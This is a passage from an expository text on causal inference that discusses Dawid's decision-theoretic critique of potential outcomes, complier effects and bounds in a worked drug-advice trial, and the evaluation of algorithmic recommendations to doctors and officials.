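The ulcer lawsuit depends on what would have happened to one man without the free sample, which nobody can observe. The four types raise the same difficulty, because each patient hears only one recommendation. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argues that researchers should do without such ideas when they predict what a treatment will do. His argument has three premises:

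1. Nobody can observe both D(0) and D(1), or both Y(0) and Y(1), for the same patient.
2. Data therefore can't test an assumption about how the two go together, although a researcher's conclusions may depend on it.
3. Predicting the effect of a treatment doesn't require any such assumption.

Users of potential outcomes generally accept the first premise and much of the second, so the dispute is mostly about the third. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) defends it with the example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. She needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes the aspirin and one if she doesn't. She then chooses the option whose distribution she prefers. She doesn't need to consider how long the same headache would have lasted under the other choice. If she is unsure of the distributions,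 she needs beliefs about each, but any connection between those beliefs doesn't affect her decision.

Dawid rejects the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). His objection does not apply to the average effect of a treatment, because E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] uses each outcome's distribution separately.

Another objection is that it is fatalistic to assign patients types, because this assumes their behaviour is settled before anyone gives advice. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, ask what could fix a patient's type. Suppose uptake is a function D = f(Z,U) of the recommendation Z and background factors U, such as age and medical history. Anyone who measured U could then predict without error how the patient would respond to either recommendation, which is hard to believe. If U is only the patient's name, the function predicts nothing, and there may be no measurement that could reveal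 who is a complier.

Dawid and Didelez add that complete determinism would leave no room for free will, including the freedom to choose how to intervene. This part of the complaint is weaker, because a patient's responses could be fixed in advance even if the physician's choice is not, and in a trial the choice is random anyway. It is harder to say whether there is any fact about what a patient who decides on a whim would have done if given the opposite advice.

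The principle of conditional excluded middle holds that a patient either would have taken the drug if advised to or would not have. Without it, some patients might belong to none of the four types. *The Logic of Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that Dawid's objection closely mirrors David Lewis's 1973 criticism of his fellow philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had adopted the principle in 1968. Pearl defends the principle, suggesting that the success of causal inference supports it, but that support is weak wherever researchers can get the same results without the principle.

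### Background factors instead of types

Dawid and Didelez describe the instrument with two conditions, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given":

U ⊥ Z

Y ⊥ Z | (D, U)

Random assignment makes the first condition true. The second condition, the exclusion restriction, is that among patients with the same background and uptake, the chance of recovery does not depend on the advice.

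Suppose that some patients in the worked trial are robust and the rest are frail, and that nothing else influences both uptake and recovery.

| | Robust | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per 100 in each arm | 40 | 60 |
| Take the drug if advised to | 36 | 34 |
| Take the drug if advised against it | 16 | 4 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 85% | 10% |

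These figures reproduce every count in the trial. Of the patients who take the drug on advice, 36 robust and 17 frail ones recover, for a total of 53. Of those who take it against advice, 16 robust and 2 frail ones recover, for a total of 18. Under either recommendation, all robust takers and half of frail takers recover, so the two groups' recovery rates, 76 and 90 per cent, differ only because the second group has a larger share of robust patients. The table doesn't include what any patient would have done on the opposite advice.

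A researcher who measured frailty could check this directly. If frail people who took the drug recovered more often when advised to take it, either the advice would have an effect of its own or U would be missing a factor, such as a gene, that influences both uptake and recovery. U has to include every such factor, and in practice researchers can measure only a few. So Dawid's condition is usually no easier to test than the original restriction, although it concerns things that someone could in principle measure.

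It is also weaker than the 1996 version, because it restricts recovery rates and not each person's outcome.

Both conditions describe only what happens when patients choose for themselves. To predict what would happen if the physician gave or withheld the drug, Dawid adds an indicator F, which records whether the physician does either of these or leaves the choice to the patient. F works like the atomic intervention of the previous section and has no probability distribution. The other conditions hold for each value of F, and there are two new ones:

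(Z, U) ⊥ F

Y ⊥ F | (D, U)

The intervention must not change the advice or the mix of patients. A frail patient who takes the drug must also have the same chance of recovery whether she chose it or the physician gave it to her. This second condition can fail even when the exclusion restriction holds. For example, if nurses give the drug at fixed times and frail patients do better than they would at home, the trial will understate the benefit of giving it to everyone.

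### What follows without types

The conditions are enough to set limits on the drug's average effect over all patients. Dawid and Didelez cite a 2003 paper by Dawid on influence diagrams and partial compliance as one of the works that set such limits. In the worked trial, the limits are 7 and 57 percentage points, the same as with potential outcomes. Dropping the types doesn't widen the range, because a group in which everyone has a 50 per cent chance of recovery produces the same counts as a group in which half are certain to recover and the rest are certain not to.

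The ratio also keeps a meaning. Write e(u) for the effect of the drug on patients with background u, and g(u) for the amount by which the advice raises their uptake. Among these patients, the advice raises the recovery rate by g(u) × e(u), so

ratio = Σᵤ P(u) g(u) e(u) / Σᵤ P(u) g(u)

This ratio is an average of the drug's effects that gives more weight to groups whose uptake the advice changes more. In the example, the advice raises uptake by 50 points in both groups, so each group's weight is its share of patients. The drug's effect is 15 points for robust patients, who make up 40% of the total, and 40 points for frail patients, who make up 60%, so the ratio is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30. If the advice had mainly persuaded frail patients, the ratio would have been closer to 40.

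The ratio equals the average effect over everyone if the advice changes every group's uptake equally, or if the drug has the same effect on every group. The second condition is built into the textbook equation with a single β₁. Dawid and Didelez give linearity as an example of the extra assumptions that identify the average effect. If neither condition holds, the ratio is still a proper weighted average of the groups' effects as long as the advice doesn't lower uptake in any group. This last condition is a version of monotonicity that applies to uptake rates instead of individuals.

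The table does not determine how many compliers there are. If, among equally frail patients, the decision under one recommendation were unrelated to the decision under the other, about 3 in every 100 patients overall would be defiers. If a single willingness to take the drug governed both decisions, there would be no defiers. Both assumptions give the same counts in the trial and the same predictions about new patients.

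Dawid and Didelez accept the complier effect when background factors completely determine how a patient responds to advice. An economist might model patients as ideally rational. Someone who knew their preferences could then identify the compliers in advance and study the drug's effect on them. An experimental psychologist would object that people often don't do what they say they will. If that unpredictability is irreducible, Dawid and Didelez think it makes no sense to ask who the compliers are. This seems too strict, since a patient's decision could be a fact even if nobody could have predicted it, although a clinic still couldn't treat compliers differently without being able to identify them.

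Dawid's version has a clearer advantage in studies that use genes as instruments. Researchers may use a gene to estimate how a risk factor affects a disease. Often the gene they measure is associated with the risk factor only because people tend to inherit it together with another gene that affects the risk factor. Changing the measured gene alone would then change nobody's risk factor, so there would be no compliers. The conditions with U can still hold, because they require only that the gene and the risk factor be associated.

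### The replies

Five years before Dawid's 2000 paper, Heckerman and Shachter defended counterfactual questions on practical grounds. They reported that decision makers were comfortable with the question underlying limited unresponsiveness. That question is also easier than Dawid's in one respect, because the physician doesn't have to list every background factor that matters.

But being comfortable with a question about what a patient would do under the other recommendation doesn't show that it always has an answer. Limited unresponsiveness assumes that each state of the world fixes what the patient would do under both recommendations. If a patient acts on a whim, the physician could include the whim in the state. This works only if there is a fact about which whim she would have had on the opposite advice, and Dawid doubts there is.

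Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, reply that researchers can use potential outcomes without making assumptions about how they relate to one another. In their single-world models, each assumption concerns the outcomes under one combination of interventions. Researchers can assume that Y(1) is independent of the treatment a patient would choose, and separately that Y(0) is, without assuming anything about the two jointly. Richardson and Robins share Dawid's dislike of untestable assumptions. They so criticise Pearl's assumption of independent disturbances, which lets researchers draw conclusions that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish.

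Their approach gives the trial an exclusion restriction in almost the same form as Dawid's. The distribution of Y(z,d) among patients with the same U does not depend on z. Researchers may also assume that, for a given d, each person's Y(z,d) is the same for every z, but Richardson and Robins's results don't require this.

Richardson and Robins also make four criticisms of Dawid's 2020 theory, though they consider it a marked advance on his earlier work. Their main criticism is that Dawid uses the treatment a patient would receive if nobody intervened (the intended treatment) to justify his conditions, but then removes it from his final diagrams. They imagine a supplement manufacturer whose customers have lower cholesterol than other people, perhaps because they are healthier to begin with. The manufacturer hires a company to run a trial and tells it that repeat business depends on confirming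 the result. The company alters the measuring software until the trial's figures match those from the original comparison. The outcomes for each treatment are now the same in both studies, so Dawid's final diagram can't distinguish this case from one in which the supplement works. Including the intended treatment reveals the difference, because people inclined to take the supplement still do better than others assigned the same treatment.

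Their other criticisms are more technical:

- Dawid's diagrams include variables that completely determine one another, so the standard graphical test can miss some independences.
- His two main conditions do not imply every independence that the diagrams show.
- One of his proofs has a gap, which Richardson and Robins fill.

They remove these problems by keeping the intended treatment and dropping the treatment actually applied. The result differs from their own theory only in its labels. They also ask why Dawid won't treat the outcomes under different interventions as variables that exist together, if the intended treatment is settled before anyone decides whether to intervene. They see no clear benefit in linking the two cases only through distributions.

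Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, accepts that the proof had a gap and that the two theories are essentially the same, but still considers the intended treatment inessential. He argues that the problem is still causal because someone about to undergo the company's rigged procedure could use the data to predict its result. That is correct, but a customer wants to know about her actual cholesterol, and his theory can express her question only if F refers to an honest trial.

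Neither theory defines a complier from one intervention at a time, because that takes both D(0) and D(1).

### Which questions need both outcomes

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| How many more patients recover if the physician recommends the drug? | The recovery rate under each recommendation |
| How many more would recover if everyone took it than if nobody did? | The recovery rate under each policy |
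| How much does the drug help compliers? | What the same person would do under both recommendations |
| Did the advice cure this patient? | The same person's outcome under both recommendations |

Dawid's third premise holds here. A physician who wants as many patients as possible to recover needs only the first row, where 59 per cent is higher than 44 per cent whatever the mix of types.

It stops holding if she cares about the comparison between a patient's two outcomes, not only the outcomes themselves. Suppose she gives a recovery that her advice prevents three times the weight of one that it causes. If the recommendation prevents h recoveries per hundred patients, it must cause 15 + h, so its score is 15 + h − 3h = 15 − 2h. Even without defiers, h could be anywhere from 0 to 15, which puts the score between +15 and −15. She could not narrow that range with a trial of the advice alone.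 Dawid (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calls an approach to treatment decisions proposed by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided" and defends ordinary decision theory, which in this case would compare 59 with 44. The objection to the physician's rule is that it could lead her to accept 15 fewer recoveries per hundred patients to avoid harms that nobody could ever identify.

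The last row of the table is different. The patient in the previous section took the drug on advice and recovered. If there are no defiers, the chance that the advice cured her is between 28 and 57 per cent. Neither the two recovery rates nor single-world assumptions can narrow this range. Dawid accepts in his 2024 reply that potential outcomes "seem unavoidable" for such questions.

Background factors can still help. In the example with robust and frail patients, again assuming no defiers, the advice cured 3 of the 36 robust patients who took the drug and recovered, so the chance that it cured any one of them is 8 per cent. For frail patients who took the drug and recovered, the chance is between 71 and 88 per cent. It is a range because 15 of the 30 frail compliers recover with the drug and 3 recover without it, and anywhere from none to all of those 3 could be among the 15.

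## Choosing whether to recommend, require or forbid

A physician about to advise a new patient has to compare her options, so she must say what a cure is worth and what the drug costs. Suppose a cure is worth v and treating one person costs k, which covers the price of the drug and its side effects. If nothing else matters, recommending the drug rather than advising against it gains, per patient,

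v × (effect of advice on recovery) − k × (effect of advice on uptake)

Under the exclusion restriction, and with no defiers, the effect on recovery is the share of compliers multiplied by the complier effect. The effect on uptake is the share of compliers. So

gain = P(complier) × (complier effect × v − k)

With v = 100 and k = 10, the worked trial gives 0.5 × (0.30 × 100 − 10) = 10 per patient.

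The sign of the gain depends only on the term in brackets. At these values, the physician should recommend the drug if treating a person costs less than 30, whether 5 or 50 per cent of patients would follow her advice. Always-takers and never-takers drop out of the calculation because the recommendation changes nothing relevant for them.

That stops being true if the advice has a cost or benefit of its own. Write A for the average value of everything the advice does other than by changing uptake. Then

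gain = P(complier) × (complier effect × v − k) + A

If recommending the drug takes an extra ten minutes, which count as a loss of 4, A is −4 and the gain falls from 10 to 6. If instead the only effect besides uptake is that each never-taker worries after refusing, and the worry counts as a loss of 20, A is −0.30 × 20 = −6 and the gain is 4. The share of compliers now affects the choice. With 15 per cent compliers instead of 50, the first part of the formula is only 3, so a recommendation with an A of −4 is no longer worth giving. To find A, the physician has to consider each outcome she cares about separately, as limited unresponsiveness requires.

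### When the physician needs the assumption

For this choice, the physician could have used the two intention-to-treat effects, which don't depend on the exclusion restriction, instead of the complier effect. Valuing 15 cures at 100 each, subtracting 50 treatments at 10 each and dividing by a hundred patients also gives 10. In a passage that Girard and Guyonvarch quote, Angrist and co-authors (1996) called the assumptions behind the complier effect "substantially stronger" than those behind the intention-to-treat effect. They told researchers to weigh this when deciding which effect to report.

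The exclusion restriction matters when the physician wants to explain the 15 extra cures or use them to predict the results of a different policy. Suppose she replaced the consultation with a leaflet that persuaded the same 50 patients in every hundred to take the drug. If all 15 extra cures came from the drug, the leaflet would also produce 15. But if the consultation itself caused three of them, by frightening some never-takers into giving up smoking, the leaflet would produce only 12.

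If each treatment costs 10, the leaflet is worthwhile either way, gaining 10 or 7 per patient. If each treatment costs 27, the consultation gains 15 − 13.5 = 1.5 per patient, but the leaflet loses 1.5 if it produces only 12 cures. At that cost, a physician who wrongly assumed the exclusion restriction would print the leaflet at a loss, although recommending the drug in person would still be worthwhile.

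### Requiring or forbidding the drug

Besides recommending the drug, a clinic may be able to require it, by making it a condition of some other treatment, or forbid it, by refusing to dispense it. We assume for now that a requirement or a ban affects patients only by setting uptake, as an atomic intervention would.

Replacing a recommendation with a requirement changes uptake only among never-takers, since everyone else already takes the drug when advised to. Of the 30 never-takers in every hundred patients, 6 recover without the drug. No never-taker in the trial took it, so the number who would recover with it could be anywhere from 0 to 30. The requirement would therefore change the number of cures per hundred patients by between −6 and +24.

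A ban, compared with advice against the drug, changes uptake only among always-takers. Of the 20 in every hundred, 18 recover with the drug, and between 0 and 20 would recover without it, so the ban changes cures by −18 to +2. The effect of treating everyone instead of nobody adds up the three types:

| Type | Cured with the drug | Cured without it | Effect per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 compliers | 35 | 20 | +15 |
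| 20 always-takers | 18 | 0 to 20 | −2 to +18 |
| 30 never-takers | 0 to 30 | 6 | −6 to +24 |
| Everyone | 53 to 83 | 26 to 46 | +7 to +57 |

The total ranges from 7 to 57 points, the same range calculated in earlier sections without splitting patients into types. The range's width, 50 points, equals the share of patients who aren't compliers.

Economists and computer scientists derived such ranges separately. Charles Manski's 1990 range requires only that average potential outcomes be the same in both arms. Balke and Pearl's 1997 range uses full random assignment and can be narrower. But Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) explain in *Going beyond LATE* that the two ranges are the same if there are no defiers (monotonicity). Both are 7 to 57 here, and assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow Manski's range.

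The clinic can now value all four policies, again with v = 100 and k = 10.

| Policy | Treated per 100 | Cured per 100 | Value per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the drug | 100 | 53 to 83 | 43 to 73 |
| Recommend it | 70 | 59 | 52 |
| Advise against it | 20 | 44 | 42 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 26 to 46 | 26 to 46 |

Recommending the drug is better than advising against it or forbidding it, since a ban is worth at most 46. The trial can't show whether recommending or requiring is better. A clinic that looks only at the worst case would recommend the drug, because recommending is worth at least 52 and requiring could be worth as little as 43. A clinic that wants to limit its possible regret would require the drug, because requiring is at most 9 per patient worse than recommending, while recommending could be as much as 21 worse than requiring.

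A decision maker of the kind Savage described would estimate how many of the 30 never-takers would recover if they took the drug, rather than use either rule. Treating them costs 300, which is worth three cures, so she should require the drug if she expects more than nine of them to recover. If she thinks it would help them as much as it helps compliers, she expects 15 to recover.

The ranges for requiring and forbidding the drug don't depend on the exclusion restriction if the clinic still gives the matching advice, recommending the drug when it requires it and advising against it when it forbids it. The outcomes of patients who would have followed that advice anyway then come from the trial arm that received it. The clinic needs to assume the restriction if it plans to impose the drug without the conversation, for instance by adding it to a routine injection.

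### Narrowing the range

Extra assumptions about the types can shrink these ranges. Chen and colleagues use two kinds in a study of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. For one, they assume that the average effect of the treatment has the same direction in every type, although individual effects may differ. For the other, they rank the types by average outcome, using characteristics measured before the experiment as a guide to which type should do better.

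In the worked trial, the first assumption would mean that the drug doesn't harm never-takers on average, since it helps compliers. Requiring it would then change cures by 0 to +24. For the second, the physician might assume that never-takers would recover no more often with the drug than compliers do. That seems reasonable, because without the drug 20 per cent of never-takers recover, compared with 40 per cent of compliers. At most 21 of the 30 never-takers (70 per cent) would then recover with the drug, so a requirement would add between 0 and 15 cures. Its value compared with a recommendation would be between −3 and +12 per patient. The clinic still can't be sure that a requirement is worthwhile, but the largest possible loss is now much smaller.

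In a test, Job Corps admitted applicants by lottery. About 73 per cent of the winners enrolled, and a few of those who lost got in anyway. Using both kinds of assumption, Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme would have raised average weekly earnings four years later by $25 to $201 among all eligible applicants. For those who took part, the range is $29 to $43.

The second range is much narrower because most participants were compliers. The first has to include never-takers, who were more than a quarter of applicants. In the preferred estimates, enrolling would have raised never-takers' earnings by at least $13 a week, but other versions of the analysis did not rule out zero. On that evidence, I would not require anyone to enrol, especially as people who turn down a free course may know of drawbacks it would have for them.

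### What control over uptake would be worth

Decision analysts use the value of control to measure how much a decision maker should want more power. It is the most she should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish it from the "value of do", the most she should pay to set the variable to its single best value.

Requiring the drug, as in the previous table, sets uptake to "yes" for everybody. If the physician expects half the never-takers to recover with the drug, she expects 68 cures per hundred patients and a value of 58 per patient, compared with 52 from a recommendation. The value of do is therefore 6 per patient. If she expects nine or fewer never-takers to recover, the value of do is zero.

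Control is worth more than this when the best treatment differs between patients. In the earlier example, the drug has an effect of 15 points in the 40 per cent of patients who are robust and 40 points in the 60 per cent who are frail. If treating a person costs the equivalent of 20 points, treatment produces a net loss of 5 points for each robust patient and a net gain of 20 for each frail one.

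| Who takes the drug | Robust, of 40 | Frail, of 60 | Gain per patient over treating nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who follow advice against it or ignore it | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Those who take it when advised to | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Frail patients only | 0 | 60 | 12 |

The first row shows who takes the drug when the physician advises against it. Her best advice is to recommend the drug, for a gain of 5. The value of do is the value of being able to treat everyone, which is another 5. The value of control is the value of being able to decide how uptake depends on frailty, which is 7. Shachter and Heckerman define the value of control using a mapping variable, because the wizard changes how uptake depends on its causes rather than just fixing the result.

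They illustrate the difference with a shop that orders stock after seeing a forecast of demand. Making the forecast accurate could be worth a lot, but forcing it to read "high" is worth nothing because the shop can then learn nothing from it.

Patients who already take the drug are a misleading guide to the value of control. In the worked trial, 53 of the 70 patients who took it on advice recovered, so a physician who learns that an advised patient will take it can expect a value of about 66, up from 52. Shachter and Heckerman call this increase of 14 the value of revelation. Most of it reflects the kind of patient who takes the drug, and forcing a never-taker to take it wouldn't make her that kind of patient. Shachter and Heckerman contrast choosing to pay no income tax with learning that you will pay none, which probably means you have lost your job.

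All these figures apply only if the wizard's intervention has no side effects. A real clinic that compels patients has to subtract any harm the compulsion itself causes, as in the earlier example where force made patients worse.

### Whether the complier effect is the right target

The physician learns about only one group from the complier effect, but other decisions depend on other groups. This limitation became the main economic objection to the complier effect in the 1990s and 2000s. Girard and Guyonvarch quote James Heckman's comment on the 1996 paper, in which he called the effect's use in evaluating policy "of questionable value" because nobody can observe who the compliers are.

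Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines a study of whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The instrument is the government's designation of some cities as infrastructure zones. The ratio gives the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation, not the average for all designated cities or for all cities. Deaton sees no general reason why the World Bank or the Chinese government should want this figure. Economists normally decide what they want to know before looking for a way to estimate it, but here they start by looking for an instrument, which then determines what they estimate.

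He objects less to the effect being local than to its being an average over a group that nobody described in advance. The effect of a station surely varies from city to city, and he thinks researchers should study why. If stations reduce poverty by getting farm produce to market, a planner who knows this can work out where to build the next one, but couldn't do so from an average over the cities that responded to a designation.

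Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, object on similar grounds. They appeal to what they call Marschak's Maxim, named after the economist Jacob Marschak, which holds that researchers should choose an estimator for its ability to answer a well-posed economic question with minimal assumptions. They argue that structural models, which spell out how people make their choices, can be more informative than instrumental variables, and that researchers can use data to test a key assumption behind these models. As Heckman (2023) tells students in his lecture notes, different instruments identify different parameters, so two valid instruments can give different answers.

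Suppose the clinic in the worked trial considers paying patients who would refuse the drug on advice alone, and the payment would persuade 10 of the 30 never-takers. The trial's complier effect of 30 points doesn't measure the drug's effect on any of these ten people. They could include all six never-takers who recover without the drug, or none of them, so the payment could lead to anything from six fewer recoveries to ten more.

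In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replied to earlier versions of both papers. He grants that the complier effect is often not what researchers set out to find. He defends estimating it because they can do so credibly, whereas estimating the effect for everyone requires further assumptions of a different kind, which are often harder to believe. He would report the two separately, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

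Sometimes, he adds, compliers are the right group to study. A government compensating men whom the Vietnam draft forced to serve would want to know how much those men lost by serving. Girard and Guyonvarch point out that the government couldn't pay them individually, since it can't tell compliers from volunteers. It could still use the estimate to decide how large a fund to set up.

Imbens accepts that the whole population may be closer to the right target for a future draft that takes nearly everyone. But if never-takers avoided service because they were medically unfit, no lottery can show what service would have done to them. I expect a wider draft would exempt such men too, so a government planning one may not need to know. A range for the average effect on everyone can therefore include people whom no policy under discussion would affect.

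Imbens also argues that researchers should publish the complier effect alongside the range for everyone, because the same range can conceal opposite results. Here are two invented trials in which half the patients are compliers and half are never-takers:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the drug on compliers | −10 points | +10 points |
| Never-takers who recover without the drug | 40% | 60% |
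| Range for the effect on everyone | −25 to +25 | −25 to +25 |

Imbens thinks a decision maker would be much less willing to give everyone the drug in the first case. This holds if she expects never-takers to respond roughly as compliers do. But if she expects half the never-takers to recover with the drug whatever happened to the compliers, her estimate for everyone is zero in both trials. So the complier effect helps with a decision about never-takers only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

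Researchers can partly check that by describing the compliers, even though they can't identify them individually. In Girard and Guyonvarch's formula, the share of compliers with some characteristic, divided by the share of the whole population with it, equals the effect of the assignment on uptake among people with that characteristic, divided by its effect on uptake overall. In the example with robust and frail patients, advice raised uptake by 50 points in both groups, so 40 per cent of compliers are robust, the same share as among all patients. If the advice had raised uptake by 20 points among robust patients and 70 among frail ones, only 16 per cent of compliers would be robust, and the complier effect would mostly reflect the effect on frail patients.

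Imbens also suggests collecting more studies. He imagines officials in California deciding whether to cut class sizes by 10 per cent. An experiment in Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools and a study of natural variation in Connecticut class sizes each measured a different effect on different children. None of them measured the effect of California's proposed cut, but if all three found benefits, he would raise his estimate of the benefit in California.

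Deaton clarified some points after this reply and stood by his argument. He often prefers to look at the relationship between the instrument and the outcome without dividing by anything. In research on foreign aid, for example, economists have used a country's population as an instrument, because large countries get less aid per head. Deaton considers that instrument invalid, since population could affect growth in other ways. He still finds it useful to know that large countries grow just as fast as small ones with similar investment, education and starting income, and he thinks it is worth asking why.

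I think Deaton's preference and Marschak's Maxim support the same approach to the physician's first decision. Whether to recommend the drug is a well-posed question, and she can answer it with the fewest assumptions by using the two intention-to-treat effects. The complier effect becomes useful when she wants to predict what will happen if the same kind of patient takes the drug for a different reason. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, proposes a compromise along these lines. It starts from the policy question, then uses an economic model of choice to work out which combination of effects would answer it, without estimating the whole model.

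### Advice to officials and doctors

Much recent research concerns advice to professionals, who decide on behalf of someone else. The assignment is whether the professional sees a computer's recommendation, uptake is what the professional then does, and the outcome is what happens to the patient.

Sierra Leone's government gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but it used to leave about 42 per cent of health facilities' requests unfilled, even when the country had enough stock overall. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, built a system that predicts demand at each facility and recommends how to divide the stock. The government chose 5 of the country's 16 districts at random to use it first, in the second quarter of 2023. Planners could override any recommendation but seldom did. The overlap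 between the actual and recommended allocations was between 0.89 and 1, where 1 is a complete match.

Patients' consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19 per cent in the five districts. A simple comparison of averages would have been unreliable with so few districts, so Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities there with a weighted mix of 746 others whose earlier consumption had followed a similar path. The government then extended the system to the whole country.

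The 19 per cent is the effect of providing the system, and the exclusion restriction is needed only to attribute that effect to better allocation. The system couldn't have raised consumption by drawing extra stock away from the control districts, because the government had fixed their supplies before the system divided up what was left. But officials and frontline workers also attended two training sessions, and the system told staff which warehouse to collect each batch from, taking account of expiry dates. Either could have put more medicine into patients' hands without changing how much each facility was due to receive. This matters to a ministry that wants to copy the allocation formula without the rest of the package.

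Dividing by uptake would also be harder than the high overlap suggests. The old procedure must have sent a good deal of stock to the same places the system recommended, so the system changed less than 95 per cent of the allocation, even with an overlap of 0.95. If the old procedure already had an overlap of 0.6, the system raised uptake by only 0.35. Dividing the effect by that increase would give about 54 per cent, which would be the effect of moving from complete disagreement with the system to complete agreement, a change no country is contemplating.

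For doctors, the effect of advice can change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects on patients:

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | The doctor has had help with every decision so far, or with none |
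| Immediate | The doctor gets help for the first time now, or still has none |
| Habituation | The doctor gets help now after having had it all along, or for the first time |
| Skilling | The doctor loses the help now after having had it all along, or never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital deciding whether to install an alert permanently needs to know the global effect, but a short pilot mostly measures the immediate one. Suppose an alert at first works like the advice in the worked trial, but doctors later ignore half the alerts they would once have followed. If the alerts they still follow help patients as much as before, the share of compliers falls to 25 per cent and the gain per patient falls from 10 to 5. The exclusion restriction lets the hospital predict this change in cures from the change in doctors' behaviour alone.

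Many trials decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor sees an alert. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if doctors adapt. Doctors who have learned from earlier alerts may do better on the patients without one, which makes the alert look less useful. Doctors who have come to rely on the alert may do worse on those patients, which makes it look more useful. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the alert throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest.

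They assume the exclusion restriction, which they call full mediation. It can fail for the flu reminders, because a doctor who sees an alert and decides not to act on it may still watch the patient more closely.

Wang and Baiocchi also rename the four types "concordance classes". These sort decisions by how the doctor would respond to the algorithm, and let that response depend on earlier exposure. The same doctor can therefore be a complier for one patient and a never-taker for the next. Wang and Baiocchi modelled these classes on ones that McLaughlin and Spiess used in 2024 to design algorithms that give better recommendations.

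### Advisees with something to lose

Game theorists usually model advice as a message that doesn't directly affect anybody's payoff. The recipient cares about her action and the outcome, and the message matters only if it changes what she does. Such models build in the exclusion restriction for her utility as well as for the outcome.

The assumption that a recommendation affects outcomes only through uptake is often false for professionals. McLaughlin and Spiess study what they call recommendation-dependent preferences, where the recommendation changes how much the decision maker minds a bad result. A doctor who overrides an algorithm may face an inquiry if the patient gets worse, but would not have faced one if the algorithm had made no recommendation.

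Suppose a hospital's software recommends the drug, and a doctor who overrides it loses 20 if the patient stays ill. Let v = 100 and k = 10, and suppose two patients each have a 40 per cent chance of recovering without the drug.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 45% | 20% |
| Value to the patient if treated | 45 − 10 = 35 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Value to the patient if not treated | 40 | 40 |
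| Expected blame for overriding | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Doctor's payoff from overriding | 28 | 28 |
| What the doctor does | Prescribes | Overrides |

Without the recommendation, the doctor would treat neither patient. The recommendation makes her prescribe for the first, who is 5 worse off as a result. It doesn't change what she does for the second, but it adds expected blame that makes her 12 worse off.

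The exclusion restriction holds for both patients' recoveries, since the software affects them only through the prescription. A trial would correctly find that the drug raises recovery by 5 points among patients like the first, and the formula would show that this gain isn't worth a cost of 10. The restriction fails for the doctor's own payoff, and the 12 belongs in A if the hospital cares about its staff. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, which here would be better for the first patient and for the doctor.

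Whether to require the drug also depends on what is at stake for patients. The earlier calculation set k at 10 for everyone treated, but never-takers may refuse because taking the drug is worse for them. If it would raise their chance of recovery by 30 points but its side effects make k equal to 40 for them, requiring it produces a net loss of 10 per never-taker, or 3 per patient overall, even though it adds nine cures per hundred patients. Heckman argues that studies modelled on experiments concentrate on outcomes an outsider can measure afterwards, such as a cure rate, and leave out the pain a patient expects or feels. A refusal is some evidence of that pain, though it may also come from a mistake about the drug, which the physician could correct by explaining it better.

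Patients also have to decide whether advice is worth following. In the worked trial, a coin flip determined the physician's recommendation. A patient who knew this would learn nothing from the recommendation and have no reason to change her mind. If every patient knew and reasoned this way, there would be no compliers and the trial would fail. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo et al., 2021) addresses this problem. In its model, people arrive one after another, each with private beliefs about a treatment, and a planner bases recommendations partly on chance and partly on earlier people's results. The recommendations are then informative enough to be worth following and random enough to serve as an instrument. As results accumulate, the planner can persuade people who would have ignored the first recommendations.

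The method assumes that a recommendation affects how well people do only by changing what they choose. The compliers also change as the advice becomes more convincing. Similarly, when a clinic moves from a coin-toss trial to sincere advice, more patients may follow the advice, and the trial's complier effect does not directly measure the effect on those who follow it only because they now believe it.
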